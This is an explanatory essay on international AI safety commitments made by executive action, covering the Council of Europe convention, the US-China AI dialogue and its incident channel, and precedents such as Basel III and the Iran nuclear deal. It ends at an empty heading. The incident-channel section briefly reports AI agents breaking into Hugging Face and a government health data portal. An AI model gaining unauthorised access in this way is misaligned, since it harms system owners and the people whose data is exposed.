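# Adjustable international AI safety commitments made by executive action

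## Binding and non-binding commitments, and who is bound by them

An international AI safety commitment is a promise that a government makes to other governments about how it, or the companies on its territory, will build and use artificial intelligence. For example, a government might promise to report accidents or to have powerful models tested before public release. Most proposed commitments concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and the developers that train them. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that these developers are mostly in the United States and China, while the risks are worldwide.

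Governments have made promises of this kind in everything from treaties to press statements. The form matters for AI because the technology changes quickly. A limit that made sense to the negotiators can be too loose or too strict a year later, and amending a treaty can easily take longer than that. This has led to interest in commitments that an executive (a president, or a prime minister and cabinet) can make and later change without a new vote in the legislature.

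### Three questions about one promise

People who call a commitment "binding" may mean any of three things, and a commitment can be binding in one sense without being binding in the others. It can bind the state under international law, so that other states can call a failure to comply a breach. It can bind the state's own agencies and courts, so that officials must carry it out and judges must apply it. It can also bind the developer, so that a company that ignores the rule breaks the law.

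Suppose a government promises that developers will test every model that takes more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and will do so before release. FLOP here is a count of arithmetic operations, and a limit of this sort is a compute threshold. (The number is a real one: California's Senate Bill 53 uses 10²⁶ operations to mark out frontier models.)

If a government ratifies a treaty containing the promise, the state has an obligation to the other parties. Whether a domestic court or regulator can enforce that obligation depends on domestic law. In the United States, it depends on whether the provision is self-executing, meaning that courts apply it without further legislation. Mulligan (2018), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for the US Congress, explains that many treaties are not self-executing, and that courts then generally look to any legislation or regulations that implement them.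 He cites an early Supreme Court opinion in which Chief Justice Marshall wrote that an agreement in which a party undertakes to perform some act "addresses itself to the political, not the judicial department". A promise to make developers run tests looks very much like such an agreement. Until Congress acts, or an agency finds that an existing statute gives it the power to require tests, a developer could release an untested model without breaking any law, even though its government would be in breach of the treaty.

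Conversely, if the same governments only announce the promise in a joint statement, no state has a legal obligation to any other, but a developer may still have a duty to test because domestic law already requires it. This is roughly the position in the European Union. The EU's AI Act is a regulation, and EU regulations bind companies directly as well as governments, as Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* Schwab and colleagues reviewed every provision in the rules of twenty jurisdictions and found that only the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. The sample excludes the United States and China, so it doesn't cover the domestic rules that most frontier developers face.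 It does show that a government can talk about testing, and even set up an institute to do it, without requiring any developer to cooperate.

### Four forms of commitment

In international law, a treaty is any written agreement that binds the states that join it, whatever they call it at home. American lawyers often reserve the word for agreements that the Senate has approved. To avoid confusion, it helps to say "treaty" for the broad category and "Article II treaty" for the American one, after the article of the US Constitution that provides for it. Commitments take four main forms.

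- A *non-binding instrument* is a text in which governments state commitments without creating obligations under international law. The OECD's Recommendation on AI is one. It is addressed to governments, and Golpayegani and colleagues describe it as a political commitment to make best efforts.
- A *sole executive agreement* binds the United States internationally and rests only on the president's own constitutional powers. Congress does not vote on it.
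- A *congressional-executive agreement* also binds the United States internationally, but it rests on a statute, which Congress may pass before or after the negotiation.
- A *treaty approved by a legislature* takes effect for a state only after its parliament, or part of it, has agreed. The US version is the Article II treaty, which needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present.

Either kind of executive agreement binds the United States and the other states that are party to it under international law as fully as an Article II treaty does. The forms differ in whose domestic approval they require, and therefore in how much the president can later change alone.

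An amendment changes a treaty's text and normally binds only the states that ratify the change. An adjustment changes a treaty's limits or schedules through a procedure in the treaty and needs no new ratification.

### Why ratification exists, and why it takes so long

Ratification is the act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding. It usually comes well after signature. In between, the state is in a halfway position: under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it doesn't yet have to do what the treaty requires. (The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention itself. Its courts and its executive nevertheless treat much of it as a record of customary law, Mulligan reports, and some in the Senate have disagreed.)

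The gap between signature and ratification gives people who didn't negotiate a treaty a chance to refuse it. A treaty can commit a country to pass laws and spend money, which legislatures normally decide, but the negotiators work for the executive. In the United States, the Senate was perhaps meant to advise during negotiations as well. In August 1789, George Washington went to the Senate in person to consult it about treaties with the Southern Indians, and observers recorded that he left vowing never to do so again. Presidents since then have generally finished negotiating before asking for the Senate's consent. The Senate can still attach conditions to its consent, and the president can't ratify the treaty without accepting them. If the Senate wants to change the text of the treaty, the other parties must also agree, which may mean reopening a finished deal.

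Much of the delay comes from routine procedure. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on why the first AI treaty has stalled, lists parliamentary votes, consultation between ministries, legal compliance reviews and the drafting of new domestic rules. North Macedonia signed that treaty in May 2026 but still had to complete a pre-ratification analysis and align its national law, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. The process takes time even between two willing governments. Britain and Germany signed a friendship treaty that covers AI among much else in July 2025, and it entered into force almost fifteen months later, on 8 October 2026, as Report.az reported in *Британия и ФРГ ратифицировали договор о сотрудничестве в обороне и ИИ* (2026).

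An executive can sometimes take on a binding treaty obligation without going through parliament, depending on the country and the subject. For example, twenty-nine states signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Russia accepted it by government decree, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

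### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law has stalled. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can also join the treaty. It is usually called the first binding international treaty on AI, but although it is binding in form, it has had little binding effect so far.

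The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. By October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed twenty states and the EU as signatories, and only the EU as having ratified. A Council of Europe leaflet gives the same totals and adds that the signatories include all G7 members. This is true only if France, Germany and Italy are counted through the EU, since none of the three has signed in its own name.

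The Convention is therefore not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. According to LexBlog's summary of the rule, it then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The EU's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from member states. If all four arrived before the end of October 2026, the Convention would begin binding its parties on 1 February 2027.

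The EU took twenty months to ratify the Convention after signing it, even though it already had a detailed AI law and had little new legislation to write. The Commission proposed concluding the Convention nine months after signature (European Commission, *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). The European Parliament then approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but the Council of the EU still had to give its own approval (Sud.ua, *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*). The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

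Portfolio describes this situation with a phrase from the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, "expressive hard law", meaning that the instrument is a real treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. Once in force, the Convention would set up a Conference of the Parties to interpret it and monitor how states carry it out. The article also suggests that some governments may be delaying out of self-interest, because they would rather not start that process while their competitors stay outside it. This is conjecture, but it is consistent with the fact that signing has been popular while only the EU has gone further.

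Even in force, the Convention would do little about the testing promise. Article 3 requires each party to apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). For all other private actors, including nearly every frontier developer, a party must "address risks and impacts" but may choose how. Each party declares whether it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to these actors or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it will apply the principles through the AI Act, and the draft decision on EU Monitor makes that Act, with other EU law where relevant, the only means of implementation. Developers in the EU will therefore answer to the AI Act, as they did before.

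The article also excludes national defence and lets parties exclude activities that protect national security. It exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A rule about testing before release would largely fall under this research exemption.

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) draws on interviews about the negotiations to explain the treaty's text. Congress was still debating AI regulation, so the Biden administration had only the tools that existing law gave it, such as executive orders. Its negotiators didn't want to get ahead of domestic policy and pressed for a treaty about government uses of AI. Canada, Japan and the UK also wanted flexibility on private companies. The European side could give way because the AI Act would cover its own market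 regardless, and it cared more about wide participation. Civil society groups warned that the result could be a declaration of principles with little binding force. Hoxtell calls the outcome an exemption for most private-sector activity. That seems slightly too strong, given the duty to address risks, but the practical effect is similar. The American difficulty is likely to recur in any AI treaty, because an executive can't promise much about private companies without a supporting statute.

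A party may amend its declaration on private actors "at any time". At the international level, it can therefore change the part of the Convention that matters most to developers by writing to the Secretary General, without asking the other parties. Its own constitution determines whether its parliament must agree first.

### What is on offer in late 2026

The Hiroshima code, which G7 leaders issued in October 2023, addresses developers directly. It lists actions that organisations developing the most advanced AI systems may take voluntarily. AlgeriaTech counts the Hiroshima process among the frameworks that create no legal obligations. A developer's home government has no duty to make it follow the code.

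The remaining three texts in the current set are the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, the AI dialogue that Axios described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the White House accord that the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026).

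| Instrument | Who signed | Does it bind? | Whom does it bind? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention (2024) | Twenty states and the EU; only the EU has ratified | Not yet in force | Once in force, the states and organisations that ratify; developers only through domestic law | The parties, by amendment; each party alone for its declaration on private actors |
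| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | No signature; G7 leaders issued it | No | Nobody; it addresses developers | The G7 governments |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Sixteen developers at launch | No | Nobody; the companies made pledges about themselves | The companies |
| US-China dialogue (2026) | The two governments announced it | No; it is an arrangement to talk | Nobody | The two governments |
| White House Accord (2026) | President Trump and six technology companies | No | Nobody; it addresses the six companies | The president and the companies |

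As of October 2026, nothing in the table imposes a legal duty on any developer, and the one instrument in treaty form still needs four more ratifications.

Someone drafting a new commitment on testing must decide whether it needs legal force before setting a threshold. A non-binding deal is the quickest to make and revise. A binding one needs legal authority, which in the United States comes from a statute or the president's own powers, and in China, the EU and the UK from whatever power the executive has to make agreements without a parliamentary vote. The drafter then writes the procedure for adjusting the limits, followed by the thresholds themselves, the time limits and the terms of exit. Next, domestic law has to turn the government's promise into a duty on developers. Company pledges may cover part of what the law leaves open, and the drafter also needs to plan for companies and governments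 that break their word. The drafter can then judge how long the arrangement would last and what it could not secure under any choice of instrument.

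## Making a deal without legal force

A non-binding deal can be as long and exact as a treaty. Whether a text binds its authors under international law depends on whether they meant it to, and they show this mainly through their choice of words. The British Foreign Office, in its guidance on treaties and memoranda of understanding, gives negotiators a separate vocabulary for each kind of text. Some of the pairs are:

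| In a treaty | In a non-binding instrument |
|---|---|
| shall | will |
| agree | decide, accept |
| parties | participants |
| obligations | commitments |
| agreement | arrangement |
| enter into force | come into effect |

In non-binding texts, American drafters often prefer "intends to" or "should" to "will", which a reader could take for a promise. A treaty version of the testing promise might read "each party shall ensure that developers test every model above 10²⁶ FLOP before release". A non-binding version could keep the same threshold and test but say that each participant "intends to have" developers test those models.

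The closing clauses also help show whether a document is binding. A treaty usually ends with clauses on how states ratify it and when it enters into force. Drafters of a non-binding text leave these out. Article 102 of the UN Charter also requires UN members to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat. In 1975, thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act, a long set of commitments on European security and human rights, and wrote into it that it was not eligible for registration. Many drafters of non-binding texts also state that the document creates no obligations under international law.

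### When a text binds anyway

A document called "minutes" or a "joint statement" can still be legally binding. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Bahrain and Qatar signed minutes of a meeting about their territorial dispute, and Qatar later relied on them to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Bahrain's minister protested that he had never meant to conclude a binding agreement. In 1994 the Court held that the minutes bound both states because the text listed commitments that both governments had accepted. It gave no weight to what the minister said he had intended.

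A government can even bind itself without an agreement with another state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because French leaders had made them openly and intended to be bound.

The risk is greater for an exact text, because a numerical limit with a start date and a dispute procedure looks more like a legal obligation than a general hope for cooperation does. A drafter who wants the detail without the obligation should include the disclaimer, use the softer verbs throughout, and get the other side to confirm that it reads the text the same way.

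### What governments gain and lose

The political scientist Charles Lipson gave four reasons for this choice in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991). Governments may want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, avoid a fight over ratification, stay free to renegotiate as circumstances change, or finish quickly. His category of informal agreements also includes some executive agreements, but all four reasons apply to texts without legal force.

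One of his examples is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. As part of the settlement, Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. The Soviets sent a letter recording the assurance, and Robert Kennedy handed it back. The missiles were gone by the following April. A treaty would have been far too slow, and a public promise would have lost President Kennedy support among his allies and at home.

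The same features also have drawbacks. A government that ratifies a treaty publicly stakes its reputation on keeping it, which is much of the reason other governments believe the promise. An informal deal puts less of that reputation at risk, and the participants can more easily disagree later about what they promised. If governments can tighten a compute threshold by exchanging letters, one of them can also drop it by sending a letter.

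Secrecy is less useful for an AI deal than it was for the 1962 deal over missiles in Turkey, at least when developers need to know about the promise to carry it out. American officials are also less free to keep a deal secret than they were then, because federal law now requires them to report some non-binding instruments to Congress.

### The United States and China, from Lima to Shenzhen

In May 2024 American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House recorded this in one sentence of its account of the meeting, with no definitions, deadline or procedure for checking compliance.

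Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the two governments resumed talks in 2026, calls the Lima statement their only concrete understanding on AI. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US government changed in 2025, and Asia Society attributes this mainly to who staffed it. The American leads were a senior director at the National Security Council and an acting special envoy at the State Department, and the envoy's position also disappeared.

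Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI between their governments when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The proposal did not include chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

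Four days later China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The foreign ministry was more guarded. Asked the same day whether China had agreed to a hotline, its spokesman referred the reporter to the responsible department (第一财经, *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？*, 2026).

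The White House published its account of the deal late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
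| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alert channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the State Council kept calling it AI. The difference between "by" and "in" could have mattered more, since an October meeting would have satisfied the American version but arguably not the Chinese one. With two separate texts, neither side can point to a shared one to settle such a question.

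Both governments used the verb "agreed", which is in the treaty column of the British list. That is weak evidence of an intention to be bound, because each side published its own summary of the summit, with no final clauses and almost no detail. The form was quick to use, with only five days between Bessent's proposal in Manhattan and the White House announcement.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the next summit would lead the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also hoped for a direct channel through which they could warn each other of serious incidents. Exchanging practices is a much smaller commitment than the testing promise because it requires nothing of developers.

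Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI became public the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the scope in three ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human. If humans launched an operation and an AI system then picked the targets with no human review, this would violate the first version but comply with the third.

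Neither government put the understanding in a written statement after the talks, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Neither has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese side published a broader and vaguer remark by Xi, who said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). He may have meant to include military decisions, but the remark doesn't mention them.

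Trump's remarks leave the scope just as open. He told NBC that he and Xi both thought at least minimal limits on AI were a good thing, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026)). He also told Fox News that the two countries would work together on sensible rules for AI, according to *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

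The Shenzhen commitment was broader than the Lima one, since nuclear use is only one kind of military decision, but it was less well documented. A later US president who wanted to keep it would have to work out its terms from a cabinet member's interview.

The two sides set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November (聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). The presidents' next chance to add anything is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend (АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)). AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as unfinished business for that meeting.

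### What the incident channel still lacks

Shortly before Shenzhen, the alert mechanism was not yet operational, and the two governments still relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA (2026). They had not published a threshold for sending an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that they also had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert arrived.

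The threshold is the hardest of these to settle, and analysts who spoke to VOA in the autumn suggested different ones. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

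The two tests would give different results for recent incidents. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. That would trigger an alert under Triolo's test but perhaps not under Chan's. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo's test would not cover that breach, because the portal was in neither the United States nor China.

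A government also has to know about an incident before it can warn another government. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. He suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and argued that anything involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. The staff on each side would therefore need a direct way to reach their own leader as well as their counterparts.

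Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body modelled partly on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some use in attending. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 over the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. If an AI incident channel also stopped working during a political crisis, it would be unavailable when a malfunction is most likely to be mistaken for an attack.

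The current dialogue has a similar weakness because it takes place within trade talks. If those talks broke down, the AI dialogue would lose its forum. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

A deal without legal force also depends heavily on the two presidents, and Trump has two years left in office. He told Xi there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

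The two governments could easily fix all of this without a treaty. Their deal currently has no published terms, but they can adjust it freely. They could write a one-page annex listing the incidents that require an alert, the office on each side that receives it, and the number of hours allowed for a reply, then revise the annex at every round of the dialogue.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Larger groups can use the same form. On 15 November 2026 the US State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. VOA lists the partners as the UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All belong to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains.

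The declaration is about protecting the AI industry rather than making its products safe. It covers sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, including ports, energy and computer networks. The signatories say they will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could pose serious national security risks. In the wording VOA reports, they call for "coordinated action" and set no numerical limits, so there is little a signatory could be accused of breaching.

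Pax Silica is a useful example of how such deals can be adjusted. It began with a declaration in December 2025, which representatives of Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed alongside an American official. Less than a year later, the members issued a new text with more signatories, without having to amend the old one or wait for ratifications. The drawback is that members can keep issuing declarations without having to say which parts of the earlier ones still apply.

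### Basel III: regulators who already had the power

The most detailed limits in any of these deals apply to banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, agreed on a set of standards called Basel III in 2010, after the financial crisis. One standard is that a large international bank should fund itself with common equity (roughly, its shareholders' money) worth at least 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, up from 2 percent. The committee's decisions have no legal force under its charter.

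National authorities turned the standards into law in different ways. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued a final rule in July 2013 under powers Congress had given them long before. The EU adopted the standards through ordinary legislation. A bank that falls below the minimum breaks domestic law, even though its government could lower that minimum without breaking any international obligation.

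The committee has changed its limits several times. In January 2013 it widened the range of assets that banks could count towards a new liquidity requirement and phased the requirement in, from 60 percent in 2015 to 100 percent in 2019. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the central bankers and supervisors who oversee the committee postponed the start of its latest reforms by a year. Neither change had to be ratified by any country. But a fast international procedure was only part of what adjustment required, because domestic law also had to change. The American rule of 2013 came more than two and a half years after the committee published its standards.

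Countries have complied with Basel III fairly well because the regulators who wrote it were also the ones who would enforce it, and because each of them wanted banks in other countries to be safe. The Basel Committee reviews its members and publishes grades. In 2014 it rated the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", which embarrassed the EU but carried no legal penalty. Compliance weakened when banks fought the last reforms. American regulators proposed their version in July 2023, but the industry fiercely opposed it, and they had still not adopted it when the government changed in January 2025. The UK then delayed its own start date to January 2027.

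For an AI version to work, each major country would need a regulator that already has power over developers. Schwab and colleagues found that most governments they studied have no such regulator.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives: matching pledges

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and destroy them. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar pledges eight days later. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended Gorbachev's pledges for Russia.

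There was no joint text and nothing to ratify. Bush had reason to hurry because, after the failed coup in Moscow that August, his advisers worried about who would control thousands of small nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. His officials prepared the American pledges in about three weeks, while START, the treaty on long-range weapons that the two countries had signed in July, had taken nine years.

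Either side could adjust its pledges with another speech, as Yeltsin did. Bush had also qualified his original pledge, promising only that American ships would not carry tactical nuclear weapons "under normal circumstances". A president could abandon that pledge without amending any agreement, or could declare that circumstances were no longer normal.

The two countries removed thousands of warheads from service, and the United States finished its withdrawals by mid-1992. American officials complained in 2004 that Russia had not fully kept its pledges on weapons for ground forces, and Russia answered that these had been goodwill measures rather than obligations. The two countries never created a way to check compliance, and without inspections or an agreed count, outsiders still can't say exactly what Russia destroyed.

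The pledges worked as well as they did largely because each government wanted to be rid of the weapons anyway. Nuclear artillery shells in Germany, for instance, had lost most of their purpose by 1991. Matching pledges could also work for AI measures that governments already want to take. For example, one government could announce that it will have developers on its territory report certain incidents, and invite another to do the same. They are much less promising for a burdensome limit, such as a cap on training compute, because each side would be tempted to exceed the cap and neither could see whether the other had.

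### The Iran nuclear deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015 is the hardest test of a nonbinding deal because it set very precise limits in a text with no legal force of its own. Iran negotiated it with the United States, the UK, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU, and nobody signed it. The State Department told Congress that it consisted of political commitments and was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement.

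Iran agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. It also cut its working centrifuges at the Natanz plant to 5,060 for ten years and admitted international inspectors. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. US law had imposed many of the American sanctions but allowed the president to waive them for 120 or 180 days at a time. Barack Obama could therefore carry out his side without a new statute, but each waiver lapsed unless the president renewed it.

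The plan also provided for adjustments. A Joint Commission of the participants met regularly and settled technical questions without a vote by any legislature. For example, it decided whether enriched material that Iran could not practically recover counted toward the country's stockpile.

The participants also prepared for Iranian cheating with a mechanism called snapback. The UN Security Council wrote it into a binding resolution, 2231, which gave it the legal force that the deal's other commitments lacked. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto would restore sanctions instead of blocking them, and Russia or China could not use one to protect Iran.

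Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits. Donald Trump nevertheless announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the nuclear deal, and restored American sanctions in stages over the next six months. He didn't have to give notice, prove a breach or ask Congress. Iran stayed within the limits until mid-2019, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

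Forty-seven Republican senators had warned of this in March 2015, when they wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an agreement Congress had not approved. But Obama did not have the two-thirds Senate majority he needed for a treaty. That September, fifty-eight senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting the deal, which was too few to overcome a filibuster but more than enough to block a treaty. His alternative was probably no deal, or one that required much less of Iran.

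Under the plan, Iran risked the return of UN sanctions if it broke its commitments, but the United States faced no comparable penalty for leaving. When the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback in 2020, most members of the Security Council refused to recognise the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant. The UK, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025. The UN sanctions returned a month later, although Iran, Russia and China denied that the step was valid.

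## Making a binding agreement on the US president's authority

American presidents rarely ask the Senate to approve a binding agreement. Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 percent of the country's international agreements are executive agreements. Most of these have had some backing from Congress. In a study of the years 1946 to 1972 cited in Justia's *International Agreements Without Senate Approval*, 88.3 percent of executive agreements rested at least partly on a statute, 6.2 percent on an earlier treaty and 5.5 percent on the president's authority alone. A president who wants to bind the United States to a rule on AI testing must first find out which of these three kinds of authority he has.

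### The Circular 175 procedure

The State Department's lawyers use an internal procedure called Circular 175, after a 1955 departmental circular, to determine whether an agreement can be made on the president's authority. Under the rules in *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of the department's manual, officials may not negotiate a significant agreement, or even hold exploratory talks about one, until the secretary of state or a delegate has authorised it in writing.

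The office that wants the agreement writes an action memorandum and attaches the American draft, if there is one, and a memorandum from the Legal Adviser's office setting out the legal basis. The action memorandum must state how the department will consult Congress and whether the agreement commits money outside the approved budget. It must also state whether the agreement would require a "significant regulatory action", which roughly means a federal rule that has large costs or raises new legal questions. A duty to test every model above 10²⁶ FLOP would very likely count as one, so the department would have to consult the White House budget office before making the promise. Permission to negotiate doesn't include permission to sign, but an office can ask for both at once.

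These rules apply to revisions as well as new agreements. If a drafter expects to change a threshold twice a year, seeking new authority each time could use up much of the time an executive agreement saves. The manual allows blanket authorisations for a series of similar agreements, such as those on weather stations. It doesn't specify whether repeated changes to a single agreement would qualify, so the drafter should raise this in the first request for authority.

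The manual lists eight factors for choosing between an Article II treaty and an executive agreement, and they conflict for the testing promise. The promise would affect the whole nation, might override state laws such as California's Senate Bill 53, and would need new legislation to take full effect, all of which favour going to the Senate or to Congress. The need to act quickly and the short time any one threshold would last favour an executive agreement. Officials must also consider the degree of formality they want, the preference of Congress, and past American and international practice, though there is little practice on AI to go by. The manual does not weight the factors, so a lawyer could defend either choice.

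The Arms Control and Disarmament Act may restrict how a president can make a binding agreement on military AI. Under the act, no action under any statute may oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except through an Article II treaty or with further legislation. President Nixon therefore sent an interim agreement on strategic missiles to both houses of Congress in 1972, and they approved it. Nobody has decided whether an AI system counts as an armament under the act. The question would arise if a president tried to turn the Shenzhen understanding on human control of military decisions into a binding agreement.

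### Agreements that Congress or the Senate has authorised

Congress can authorise an agreement before anyone negotiates it. A 1792 statute allowed the postmaster general to make arrangements with foreign post offices. In 1934 Congress let the president agree on tariff cuts with other countries and put them into effect by proclamation. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court had already rejected the objection that such laws give the president legislative and treaty-making power.

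The CLOUD Act of 2018 is the most useful precedent for AI. It allows the executive to make agreements under which police in one country can request data directly from companies in the other. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) contrasts this law with broader delegations because the law limits agreements to countries with robust protections for privacy and civil liberties. The attorney general certifies that a country meets this standard and notifies Congress. The agreement can take effect 180 days later, or 90 days later for a revision, unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. The attorney general must renew the certification every five years.

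An AI statute written this way would let the executive change a threshold in about three months without a vote. Other delays can add to the statutory wait. The United States and Britain signed the first CLOUD Act agreement in October 2019, and it took effect three years later.

Opponents in Congress would usually need two thirds of both houses to stop an agreement, because the president can veto a joint resolution of disapproval. Congress can't avoid the veto by passing a resolution that never goes to the president for signature. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that such a resolution can't cancel an executive action.

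Alternatively, Congress can vote after the negotiations end, as it did on the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada in 2020. Fast-track rules can guarantee a prompt vote and rule out amendments. This would work well for the founding text of an AI agreement if the approving statute also authorised later adjustments. Otherwise Congress would have to vote on each new threshold.

An earlier treaty can also give the president this authority. In the 1950s the Supreme Court upheld an executive agreement on which country would try American soldiers accused of crimes in Japan. The Senate had consented to the security treaty that provided for the agreement, and senators knew then that it was planned. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) notes that the outcome might have been different if they had not known. The United States has not ratified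 any AI treaty that could supply such authority. If the Senate considers one, the executive should tell senators during the debate what later adjustments it expects to make.

The Obama administration went further in 2013, when it joined the Minamata Convention on mercury without a vote in either house of Congress. It reasoned that the United States could already meet its obligations under existing environmental law. In *Executive Agreements+* (2016), the legal scholars Daniel Bodansky and Peter Spiro defend this practice, arguing that a president may join agreements that complement the laws Congress has passed. Their argument doesn't help much with limits on AI training, because federal law places few duties on developers.

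### The president's own powers

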